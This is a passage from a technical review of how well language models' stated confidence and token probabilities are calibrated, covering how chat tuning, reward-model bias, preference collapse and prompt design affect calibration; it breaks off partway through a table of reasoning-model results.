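Adding up the last column would not identify an overall winner. The studies that favour stated confidence differ from those that favour sampling or token probabilities in models, questions, prompts and metrics at once, so no single difference can explain the conflict. Even within a study, the two scores usually come from different contexts. For example, Matta and colleagues ask for the rating in the conversation where the model gave its answer, but their P(True) prompt restates the question and calls the reply a "proposed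 answer". A gap between the scores may come from this change of context rather than from the difference between text and token probabilities.

A lower ECE also does not indicate better ranking. Where these studies report AUROC, stated confidence usually scores worse than the alternatives, but the evidence is limited and comes mainly from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and one Qwen model. For the stronger chat models that Tian and colleagues tested, the ranking results are about even.

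The averages also don't show how often the scores disagree about individual answers. On Natural Questions, Ni and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.22 to 0.37 between stated confidence and answer probability. In translation, the average correlation between stated scores and token probability never exceeded 0.16. Two scores that perform about equally well but rarely agree may each detect errors that the other misses, or both may be mostly noise. Combining them is one way to find out. Xiong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, weighting five sampled answers by their stated confidence. Compared with plain agreement, AUROC rose on five of six datasets but fell from 0.844 to 0.410 on the arithmetic problems, and the average stayed at 0.669.

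## Comparisons of models before and after chat tuning

Most of the models in these benchmark comparisons had already been through chat tuning, so the results cannot show how tuning affected either token probabilities or stated confidence. Yet a common explanation for the results is that preference training makes a model's token probabilities less reliable and harms its stated confidence less. Testing this explanation requires measuring both scores in the same model before and after tuning.

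Chat tuning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate example replies. In preference training, they train it further using people's choices between pairs of replies. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict which reply people would choose. It then adjusts the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

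### Early evidence from 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined language models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and found the models' probabilities badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on all three of their tests. If a tuned model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the leading option to 0.68 and raises the others to about 0.11 each.

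Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by the miscalibration, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature was enough to correct it, which suggests that tuning had mostly exaggerated existing differences between options. In earlier work on gender bias, tuned models also scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warned, though, that heavier training might cause distortions that cannot be corrected by adjusting the temperature.

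A year later, Tian and colleagues compared the log probabilities of Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF. Tuning generally made both ECE and AUC worse. The loss in AUC is potentially more serious, since recalibration does little to improve how answers are ranked by confidence. However, their AUC also falls when a model gets fewer answers right.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with good calibration before preference training and poor calibration after it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits that report with first observing the problem, although Kadavath and colleagues had described it in 2022.

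All of this early evidence concerns probability scores. Tian and colleagues add that stated confidence recovers some of the calibration lost in tuning, but they base this on their main comparison, where stated confidence usually had a lower ECE than sampling agreement in tuned models. They did not ask a base model to state its confidence. Stated confidence might have been even better calibrated before tuning, in which case tuning would have worsened both it and the probability scores.

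### Six open models, with and without the chat template

Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in their chat format, which mixes the effect of the training with that of the format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense separated the two by testing six open models in three setups: the base version, the tuned version given the same plain text, and the tuned version with its chat template. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion. The questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

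They first measured the probability of the option's letter. Chat models often open a reply with a word such as "Sure", so in the chat version they started the assistant's turn with "Answer:", leaving only the letter to fill in. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 13.1 points, from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points. ECE rose at both steps in all six models, though by very different amounts. From base model to chat format, it rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

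Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong in the chat format, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.42, as expected from a model that gives nearly 100% to every answer it picks. The paper describes these figures as covering all four options, but at that accuracy a Brier score averaged over four options could not exceed 0.36. The figures therefore probably cover only the chosen letter and are not directly comparable with the next set, which covers all four options.

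For that set, the researchers presented each of the four options as the answer and asked the model about it. They read P(True) from the token probabilities. They also had the model state its confidence in two ways, as a percentage from 0% to 100% and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Each cell lists ECE for the base model, the tuned model without the template, and the tuned model with the template, in that order.

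| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 / 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.38 / 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 / 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.32 / 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 / 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.50 / 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 / 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.40 / 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 / 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.54 / 0.55 |
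| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 / 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.53 / 0.46 |
| Average | 0.10 / 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.34 / 0.45 / 0.50 |

Tuning without the template raised ECE in all 18 combinations of model and score, including those with stated confidence. Adding the template lowered the ECE of P(True) for three of the six models and raised it for the other three, while the ECE of stated confidence mostly rose.

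In the chat format, which is how most people use these models, P(True) had a lower ECE than percentages for all six. It also had a lower ECE than phrases for all but Gemma 3 4B, where the ECE was 0.65 for P(True) and 0.55 for phrases.

However, the design favours scores that tend to be low, because only one of the four options is correct and three quarters of the rated answers are therefore wrong. Suppose a model rates everything at 85%. Its ECE in this test is 0.60, because only 25% of the answers are right. If it rated only the answers it would choose itself, and 73% of those were right, its ECE would be 0.12. The very high ECE values for percentages are therefore weak evidence of how far off the ratings would be in an ordinary conversation, where a model rates only its own answer. Comparing one score before and after tuning is safer, because both versions rate the same options.

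The ratings also aren't necessarily the ones a user would read on the screen. To stop short labels from winning merely because they are short, the researchers compared each rating's log probability with its log probability in a prompt without the question, and took the rating with the largest gain:

gain(r) = log p(r | prompt with the question) − log p(r | prompt without it)

Suppose "80%" has a probability of 0.30 with the question and 0.28 without it, while "99%" has a probability of 0.03 with the question and 0.01 without it. The method returns 99%, although the model would write "80%" ten times as often. The paper reports no comparison with freely written ratings, so it is unclear how much this affects the results.

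### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense suspected that tuned models place too much confidence in answers that appear as their own. They tested this with two versions of a prompt. In one, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn contains the answer, and the user then asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the other, the user gives both the question and the answer in one message and asks about "the answer".

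All six models gave higher average confidence to the assistant's version under all three scores. The increase ranged from 1.5 percentage points (Llama 3.1 70B with percentages) to 46.1 (Qwen3 30B with phrases). The table gives the averages over the six models.

| Score | Extra confidence in assistant's turn | ECE, base model | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
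| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Moving the answer to the user's turn removes about half of the increase in ECE for P(True) and more than four fifths of it for percentages. Phrases become better calibrated than in the base models. The researchers recommend the move as a simple fix because it requires no further training or changes to the model.

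Where the answer appears in the conversation can also change whether stated confidence or a probability score comes out ahead. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, P(True) had a lower ECE than phrases for five of the six models. When it was in the user's turn, P(True) had the lower ECE for only three, and phrases had the better Brier score for four. Two of those four were the Qwen models, whose Brier scores for phrases, 0.060 and 0.064, were the two lowest in the full results.

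The researchers propose that a model assumes it was confident in any answer that appears in its own turn, since otherwise it would have given a different one. This inference is reasonable in ordinary use, because answers a model picks itself are right far more often than answers picked at random. It misled the models here because the researchers had placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, and three of them were wrong. Sycophancy, the common tendency of models to give way to users' opinions, would instead have raised confidence when the user gave the answer.

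Kadavath and colleagues noted that models typically have no explicit way to tell their own text from text that someone else supplied, so the template markers are an important cue. In this experiment the wording was another, because "your answer" became "the answer" when the answer moved. The increase in confidence may come partly from that change in wording.

ECE also improved partly because only a quarter of the answers are right and the ratings were far too high, so anything that lowers them helps. The confidence ratings for a question's four options should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the score, and between 135% and 243% in the user's. A plot of the individual ratings shows no clear separation between right and wrong answers in most of its range. However, one group of wrong answers received up to 60% in the assistant's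 turn and close to 0% in the user's, so the move corrected a serious error for some answers.

The effect also appears in tests that don't list the options. The researchers repeated the comparison with a single proposed answer on school arithmetic (GSM8K), TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options. Average ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 higher in the assistant's turn, although the larger Qwen and Gemma models hardly changed on arithmetic. The researchers also tested one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on MMLU. Its confidence was 7.6 points higher in the assistant's turn for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases. The open models' averages put the three measures in the same order.

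### Reward models that favour high ratings

The position of the answer explains only part of the loss of calibration, because tuned models were also worse calibrated without a template. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined the reward model as a possible cause. If people tend to choose replies that sound confident, a reward model trained on their choices will score such replies higher, and the chat model will learn to produce them.

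To check this, they used RewardBench, a dataset with a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the replies. High ratings were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings were random numbers from 0 to 3. Two models scored each reply twice, once with a high rating and once with a low one. One was a reward model of the kind used in PPO, and the other was a chat model trained with DPO, which can also score replies. Both consistently gave the higher score to the version with the high rating, even for replies that people had rejected. When the preferred reply had a low rating and the rejected reply had a high one, both models chose the rejected reply much more often than they did without ratings.

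Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after preference training. They asked each version to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The versions before preference training used a range of ratings, while those after it mostly used the top of the scale.

It is less clear whether calibration got worse. The paper reports that PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC compared with the supervised model, but its results for Llama3-8B mostly do not show this. Over six datasets and two prompts, ECE fell in 9 of 12 cases, and AUROC rose in 6 and fell in 6. For Mistral-7B, ECE changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others.

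ECE could fall while ratings rose because accuracy rose much more than the ratings did. On arithmetic problems with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 0.548 to 0.739, and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the ratings were too high at every confidence level, the average rating equals accuracy plus ECE, so it rose only from about 0.985 to 0.996.

The ratings in this example also had little room to rise. The study started with a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, rather than a base model, and its ratings on these problems already averaged close to 100%, so preference training can't have caused those high ratings. The study by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense starts from the base model and so covers both stages, but it does not show how much of the damage each stage caused.

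In standard PPO training, the prompts did not ask for a rating, so a reward model biased toward high ratings could affect them only indirectly. For a stronger test, Leng and colleagues added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and left the reward model unchanged. With direct answers, the ECE of Llama3-8B was then higher than after standard PPO on five of six datasets. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.548, compared with 0.425 after standard PPO. A biased reward model would be expected to have this effect when it scores ratings directly.

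They also tried two ways of removing the bias. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on replies with random ratings attached, and teaches it to score a preferred reply higher when its rating is high and a rejected reply higher when its rating is low. The alternative, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

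Here r is the reward for the reply without its confidence rating, the average is a running average of the rewards for recent replies, and s is the confidence rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if r is one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if r is one point below. Neither method requires labels showing which answers are correct. PPO-M relies on labels that mark one reply in each pair as preferred, and PPO-C relies on whether a reply's reward is above the recent average.

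| Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, direct answers | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.718 |
| Standard PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.764 |
| PPO with requests for ratings | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.775 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.771 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.770 |

Both methods lower ECE substantially at about the same accuracy, which supports the idea that the reward affects how high the ratings are. But AUROC stays below 0.6 in every row. PPO-C brought the ratings down to roughly the right level without making them much more informative about which answers were right. (Other studies train models on whether their answers were correct, which is a more direct way to improve stated confidence.)

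### Preference collapse

A bias towards confident wording would not explain why the probabilities of option letters also became too extreme. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A model that matched their preferences would give A 70% of the probability that the two replies share. Preference training tends to push that share higher:

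p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) > share of people who prefer A

According to Xiao and colleagues, this tendency carries over to questions unrelated to preferences. Given four options, the model puts nearly all the probability on one, whether or not it is correct.

Their experiments cover four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one with RLHF. On a mix of multiple-choice tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. Fitting a temperature removed between 42% and 60% of this error, less than the nearly complete correction that Kadavath and colleagues described. Uniform sharpening of the probabilities therefore seems to explain much of the miscalibration in these models, but not all of it.

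Xiao and colleagues did better by training the models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers.

| Model | ECE after preference training | With temperature scaling | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Accuracy rose slightly in all four models. The advantage of further training over temperature scaling was less consistent on a science test outside the training questions. Further training gave a lower ECE for Olmo2 and Mistral, while temperature scaling was slightly better for the other two. A variant that also trained the models on the text of the questions raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-Tulu from 0.62 to 0.83 on the original mix, but left its ECE at 0.090. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign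 that, beyond a certain accuracy, a model can't become more accurate without losing some calibration.

The results support the remedy better than the proposed cause. None of these figures compares how divided people's preferences were with how overconfident the model became, and extra training on correct answers could help regardless of the cause. The paper calls miscalibration after preference training universal, but its four models were chosen partly because they were notably miscalibrated. It omits Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, which showed decent calibration in the paper's tests.

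If collapse only sharpened the probabilities, the order of the scores would be largely intact. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that it was not. They drew 12 answers per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, so that more varied answers counted as less confident. The AUROC of this score was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 0.778 and 0.681 on Natural Questions. (The paper calls AUROC "calibration", but it measures ranking.)

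Part of this loss may come from the sampling rather than from the model. Cox and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the probabilities further. A chat model with very sharp probabilities will then give the same answer all twelve times for many questions, so those questions are tied even if their token probabilities differ. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the chat model recovered about half of the gap while the base model hardly changed, so some of the missing information was evidently still in the chat model.

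### Does stated confidence survive tuning better?

Across the six open models, average ECE rose from base model to chat format by 0.19 for P(True), 0.22 for percentages and 0.16 for phrases. On these averages, tuning did not spare stated confidence. The P(True) figure depends heavily on Gemma 3 4B, where ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.65. Without that model, ECE rose least for P(True), by 0.10, compared with 0.21 for percentages and 0.15 for phrases, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts.

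After chat tuning, the ECE of P(True) tripled, while that of stated percentages grew by only 55%. This smaller relative increase is not a good reason to call percentages robust, because it mostly reflects how poorly calibrated they were before tuning, when their ECE was 0.39, four times that of P(True).

These results do not contradict what Tian and colleagues found about tuned models, which rated only their own answers to open questions. Both scores are flawed, but stated confidence can be better than token probability in that setting and worse when a model has to rate every option. Tian and colleagues also tested different models, including GPT-4 and Claude, which were among the strongest of their time and whose base versions were not available to outside researchers.

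The comparison with answer probability is the weakest part of the evidence. The ECE of the option letters rose by 0.16 from base model to chat format, close to the figure for phrases. However, the option-letter ECE appears to cover only the chosen answers, while the ratings cover all four options. A fair test would have each model rate only the answer it chose, before and after tuning, and compare that rating with that answer's probability.

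## Experiments that change the prompt

Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn can considerably change a model's confidence in it. Researchers have also tried adding worked examples, listing alternative answers, asking for the rating at a different time, and having the model reason first. Most of these experiments don't change the model, so differences in the score come from what the model reads or writes beforehand.

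### Worked examples and alternative answers for P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues computed P(True) for answers their base models had written. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school word problems, short Python functions and Lambada, a test of filling in a word missing from a passage. With a fixed prompt, P(True) was typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Almost all arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, whether right or wrong. Even so, the scores of the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones.

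The paper calls this setting "zero-shot", which normally means a prompt without examples, but the fixed prompt had six hand-written ones. The alternative prompt had twenty examples taken from the test itself. These improved calibration much more than AUROC. A likely reason is that examples with verdicts show the model how often answers to such questions are right. Recalibration uses labelled answers for the same purpose. Getting a well-calibrated P(True) this way therefore requires an answer key, while simply asking the model for a rating does not.

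Kadavath and colleagues also tested their longer prompt, which lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" and then asks whether one of them is true. In their example, the model judges whether "James Monroe" is the third US president after a list in which "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice. The longer prompt improved performance significantly on all the short-answer tasks. It combines P(True) with sampling agreement, because the list shows which answers recur.

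The list of sampled answers helped less with word problems and code. Agreement between answers is less informative when they are long, since two programs can differ on every line and both be correct. In a separate test, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often wrote several different correct programs for the same task, so variety was a poor sign of error. Prompts with both twenty examples and the list gave the best Brier score on every task.

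### Asking for several guesses

Stated confidence can also improve when a model considers alternative answers. Tian and colleagues asked models for one, two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. They drew on psychological research in which people became less overconfident after considering other answers. The table shows their results for GPT-3.5, with ECE first and then AUC, their measure of how accuracy changes with the share of questions answered. "Two rounds" means the model gave its rating in reply to a second message.

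| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.068 / 0.879 | 0.234 / 0.744 | 0.389 / 0.545 |
| Two guesses | 0.050 / 0.894 | 0.132 / 0.766 | 0.361 / 0.485 |
| Four guesses | 0.054 / 0.896 | 0.065 / 0.763 | 0.203 / 0.455 |
| One guess, two rounds | 0.131 / 0.855 | 0.340 / 0.677 | 0.431 / 0.483 |
| Two guesses, two rounds | 0.047 / 0.887 | 0.169 / 0.768 | 0.395 / 0.517 |
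| Four guesses, two rounds | 0.050 / 0.861 | 0.130 / 0.729 | 0.270 / 0.463 |
| One guess after brief reasoning, two rounds | 0.110 / 0.830 | 0.323 / 0.683 | 0.419 / 0.551 |
| Phrase instead of number | 0.062 / 0.884 | 0.166 / 0.703 | 0.306 / 0.503 |

On SciQ, asking for four guesses instead of one cut ECE from 0.234 to 0.065, while AUC rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. All five models had a lower ECE with four guesses on both SciQ and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, where their ratings were already close to their accuracy, the results were mixed.

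The ranking of answers did not improve in the same way. On TruthfulQA, all five models had a lower AUC with four guesses than with one, though some of this may reflect less accurate answers. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-3.5's single guesses on SciQ to 0.084, which removes most of the difference. Asking for more guesses had roughly the same effect as recalibration, but it needs no labelled answers.

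The mechanism is probably that any probability given to the alternatives leaves less for the favourite. If only one of four answers can be right, their probabilities should not add up to more than 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) makes this rule explicit in its prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, propose fewer than five answers, add "None of the above", and assign probabilities that sum to 1.

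Some models may have difficulty with a "none of the above" option. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the choices in MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even their largest model chose this option too rarely, and giving the model twenty examples did not help. Those were base models from 2022, so current chat models may handle the option better.

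Several guesses also provide an order of preference, which may be more reliable than the numbers attached to it. Xiong and colleagues drew five lists of guesses from GPT-4 and ignored the stated probabilities. Their method, called Pair-Rank, looks for a probability distribution P that best explains the order of the guesses, assuming that

Pr(u is listed before v) = P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

For example, if the only candidates are Jefferson and Adams, and Jefferson comes first in four of the five lists, the best fit gives Jefferson 0.8 and Adams 0.2. Across six datasets, this method had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement among the same samples. The average AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.676 and 0.669.

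### Asking in a second round or a new conversation

Tian and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to rate a single guess in a second round made ECE and AUC worse on all three datasets. With two guesses, the second round worsened these scores less and sometimes improved them. They list this sensitivity to the prompt as an open problem.

Later results show that a second round sometimes helps. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested three ordinary chat models and five reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Each model was tested both rating its answers in the same reply and rating them in a second round. For the ordinary models, the second round lowered ECE in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. For the reasoning models, it raised ECE in 18 of 30 combinations, lowered it in 11 and left it unchanged in one.

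The contrast is clearest on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. In the second round, calibration improved for all three ordinary models and worsened for all five reasoning models. The ECE of DeepSeek-R1, the largest reasoning model in the study, rose from 0.324 to 0.551. Zeng and colleagues' statement that the second round often harms calibration on SimpleQA holds only for the reasoning models they tested.

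Xiong and colleagues went further and asked for the rating in a new conversation. In this method, called self-probing, the model sees the question with a "possible answer" and briefly explains how likely that answer is to be correct. The idea is that people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own. Although no prompt was best on every dataset, self-probing improved on the plain prompt most consistently for GPT-4, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

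In a new conversation, the model can't see that it wrote the answer, but the errors that led it to that answer remain. Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge one another's answers using P(True). Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model was judging, possibly because smaller models made more obvious mistakes. A model's own wrong answers are harder to catch because it would usually not have written them if they had seemed implausible.

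### Numbers, phrases and hints

Replacing the number with a phrase had no consistent effect in the study by Tian and colleagues. When they converted phrases such as "Likely" using values from an existing survey of people, phrases had a lower ECE than numbers in 8 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Converting each phrase to the model's actual accuracy when using it gave much lower errors on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but this again requires labelled answers. Tian and colleagues conclude that models express uncertainty in numbers as well as in words, or better. The choice of phrases was still informative, because GPT-4 used noticeably less confident ones on TruthfulQA than on the easier datasets. (The scale also matters little in the study by Zeng and colleagues, where replacing percentages with probabilities changed ECE by less than 0.1 in every case.)

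Telling the model to be confident or cautious had little effect on calibration. Xiong and colleagues began a prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.274 with the confident prompt and 0.281 with the cautious one.

They also changed the prompt to vary the samples for sampling agreement. Some prompts included a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer, on the assumption that a model changes its answer more easily when it is unsure. For GPT-3.5, agreement among the answers to these prompts had an average ECE of 0.173 and an AUROC of 0.696. Repeating the original prompt gave 0.187 and 0.730, so the hints slightly improved calibration but made agreement worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Tentative hints worked better than confident ones, possibly because confident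 hints led the model to abandon correct answers.

### Lower calibration error without better separation

ECE can fall because ratings become lower or answers become more accurate, even if the ratings are no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

Xiong and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 include both kinds of change. Each table cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order.

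| Dataset | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Several guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.28 / 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.23 / 0.20 / 0.59 |
| Working out dates | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.23 / 0.57 | 0.33 / 0.26 / 0.74 |
| StrategyQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.66 / 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.14 / 0.61 |
| Professional law | 0.46 / 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.17 / 0.59 |
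| Business ethics | 0.67 / 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 0.30 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.12 / 0.73 |

With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28% to 80% and ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. If the confidence ratings exceeded accuracy at every level, the average rating equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 0.94 for the plain prompt and 0.90 for step-by-step reasoning. By the same calculation, reasoning changed the average rating by no more than about 0.04 on any of the five datasets. On business ethics, reasoning lowered accuracy and raised ECE by almost exactly the same amount.

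With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the GSM8K problems right and rated its confidence in every answer at 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064, but a rating that never changes can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Asking for several guesses lowered GPT-3.5's ratings. The average rating cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, so on GSM8K it was at most 0.42. AUROC rose on the other four datasets, which suggests that the ratings became somewhat better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But the model got only 23% of the GSM8K problems right with this prompt, so better confidence scores would hardly make up for losing the benefit of reasoning.

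Xiong and colleagues also tried a multi-step prompt, which asks the model to rate its confidence in each step of its solution. The ratings are then multiplied, so five steps at 95% each give an overall confidence of 77%. Like the probability of a long string of tokens, the product shrinks with every added step, whether or not the extra steps make an error more likely. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this prompt barely changed GPT-3.5's average ECE (0.24 with both) and raised its average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.60. Much of that gain came from the date problems, where AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72.

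### Reasoning before the rating

Tian and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning does not improve the calibration of stated confidence, but their evidence is mixed. Their reasoning prompt used two rounds, so it should be compared with the two-round prompt for a single guess, not with the one-round prompt. On that comparison, reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's ECE slightly on all three datasets, for example from 0.131 to 0.110 on TriviaQA. After temperature scaling, however, both ECE and the Brier score were worse with reasoning on all three, while AUC was better on two. The evidence is also limited because the prompt asked for only one sentence of explanation.

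Reasoning models write far more than that. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary chat versions from the same four model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Two of the six datasets (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) contained factual questions, and the other four contained difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked every model to solve the problem, reason about its confidence in the answer, and choose one of ten confidence levels. Three reasoning models rarely did the second step, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their reasoning to start it.

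The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the factual questions, higher accuracy does not fully explain this. GLM-Z1, for example, was 7 percentage points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart on NonambigQA, but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). The three exceptions were all multiple-choice tests where an ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues explain that the list of options gave the ordinary models a clue, and they often chose 95% when their own answer was among the options and 85% when they had to pick the closest one.

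The count of 33 calls for some caution because two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures on every dataset in the main results, which suggests a copying error. Leaving one of them out would still leave a count of 27 of 30.

### Which parts of the reasoning help

Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model immediately answer and rate its confidence. For the reasoning models, calibration generally improved as more of the reasoning was kept, while accuracy on the factual questions stayed fairly stable. For the ordinary models, calibration usually showed no clear trend and sometimes got worse.

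They then edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it to rate its answers again. They used GPT-4.1 to remove either hedging words, such as "maybe", or passages where the model explored alternatives and went back on earlier steps. The table gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Text before the rating | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
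| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 |
| Without hedging words | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE to about the same level as removing all the reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that alternative answers reduce overconfidence. Removing explicit reasoning about confidence had a much smaller effect. Removing hedging words made the ratings too high but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because on TriviaQA the model rated almost every answer either 95% or 65% and was usually right at 95%. The edits show that the rating depends on the written text, though heavily edited reasoning is also unlike anything the model would normally write.

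In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary chat models three examples of a reasoning model's work and asked them to reason the same way. All the models improved on every calibration metric for both factual datasets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Since the models were not retrained, the improvement must have come from the prompt and the reasoning it produced.

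The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same ordinary models mostly had better results in the study's main comparison, where GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.084. Compared with those results, most of the gains are smaller, and the AUROC of Qwen2.5 on NonambigQA falls from 0.720 to 0.696. Adding "Wait" to make reasoning models continue reasoning did not necessarily improve their calibration.

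A rating given before any reasoning measures something different from one given after the answer. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of how to train such ratings, separates the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that a particular answer is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts. The ideal rating beforehand is 60% every time, but a perfect judge of the finished answers would give 100% to six of them and 0% to the other four. An experiment that compares ratings from before and after reasoning therefore changes what the model is rating as well as how much it has written.

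### Where reasoning models do worse

Zeng and colleagues obtained less favourable results on factual questions. They compared ordinary chat models with two kinds of reasoning model. One kind was trained on examples of reasoning written by a stronger model, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, which they compared with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, was trained somewhat differently. The table shows ECE for the 32-billion-parameter models and the DeepSeek pair.

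| Model | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate science (GPQA) | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
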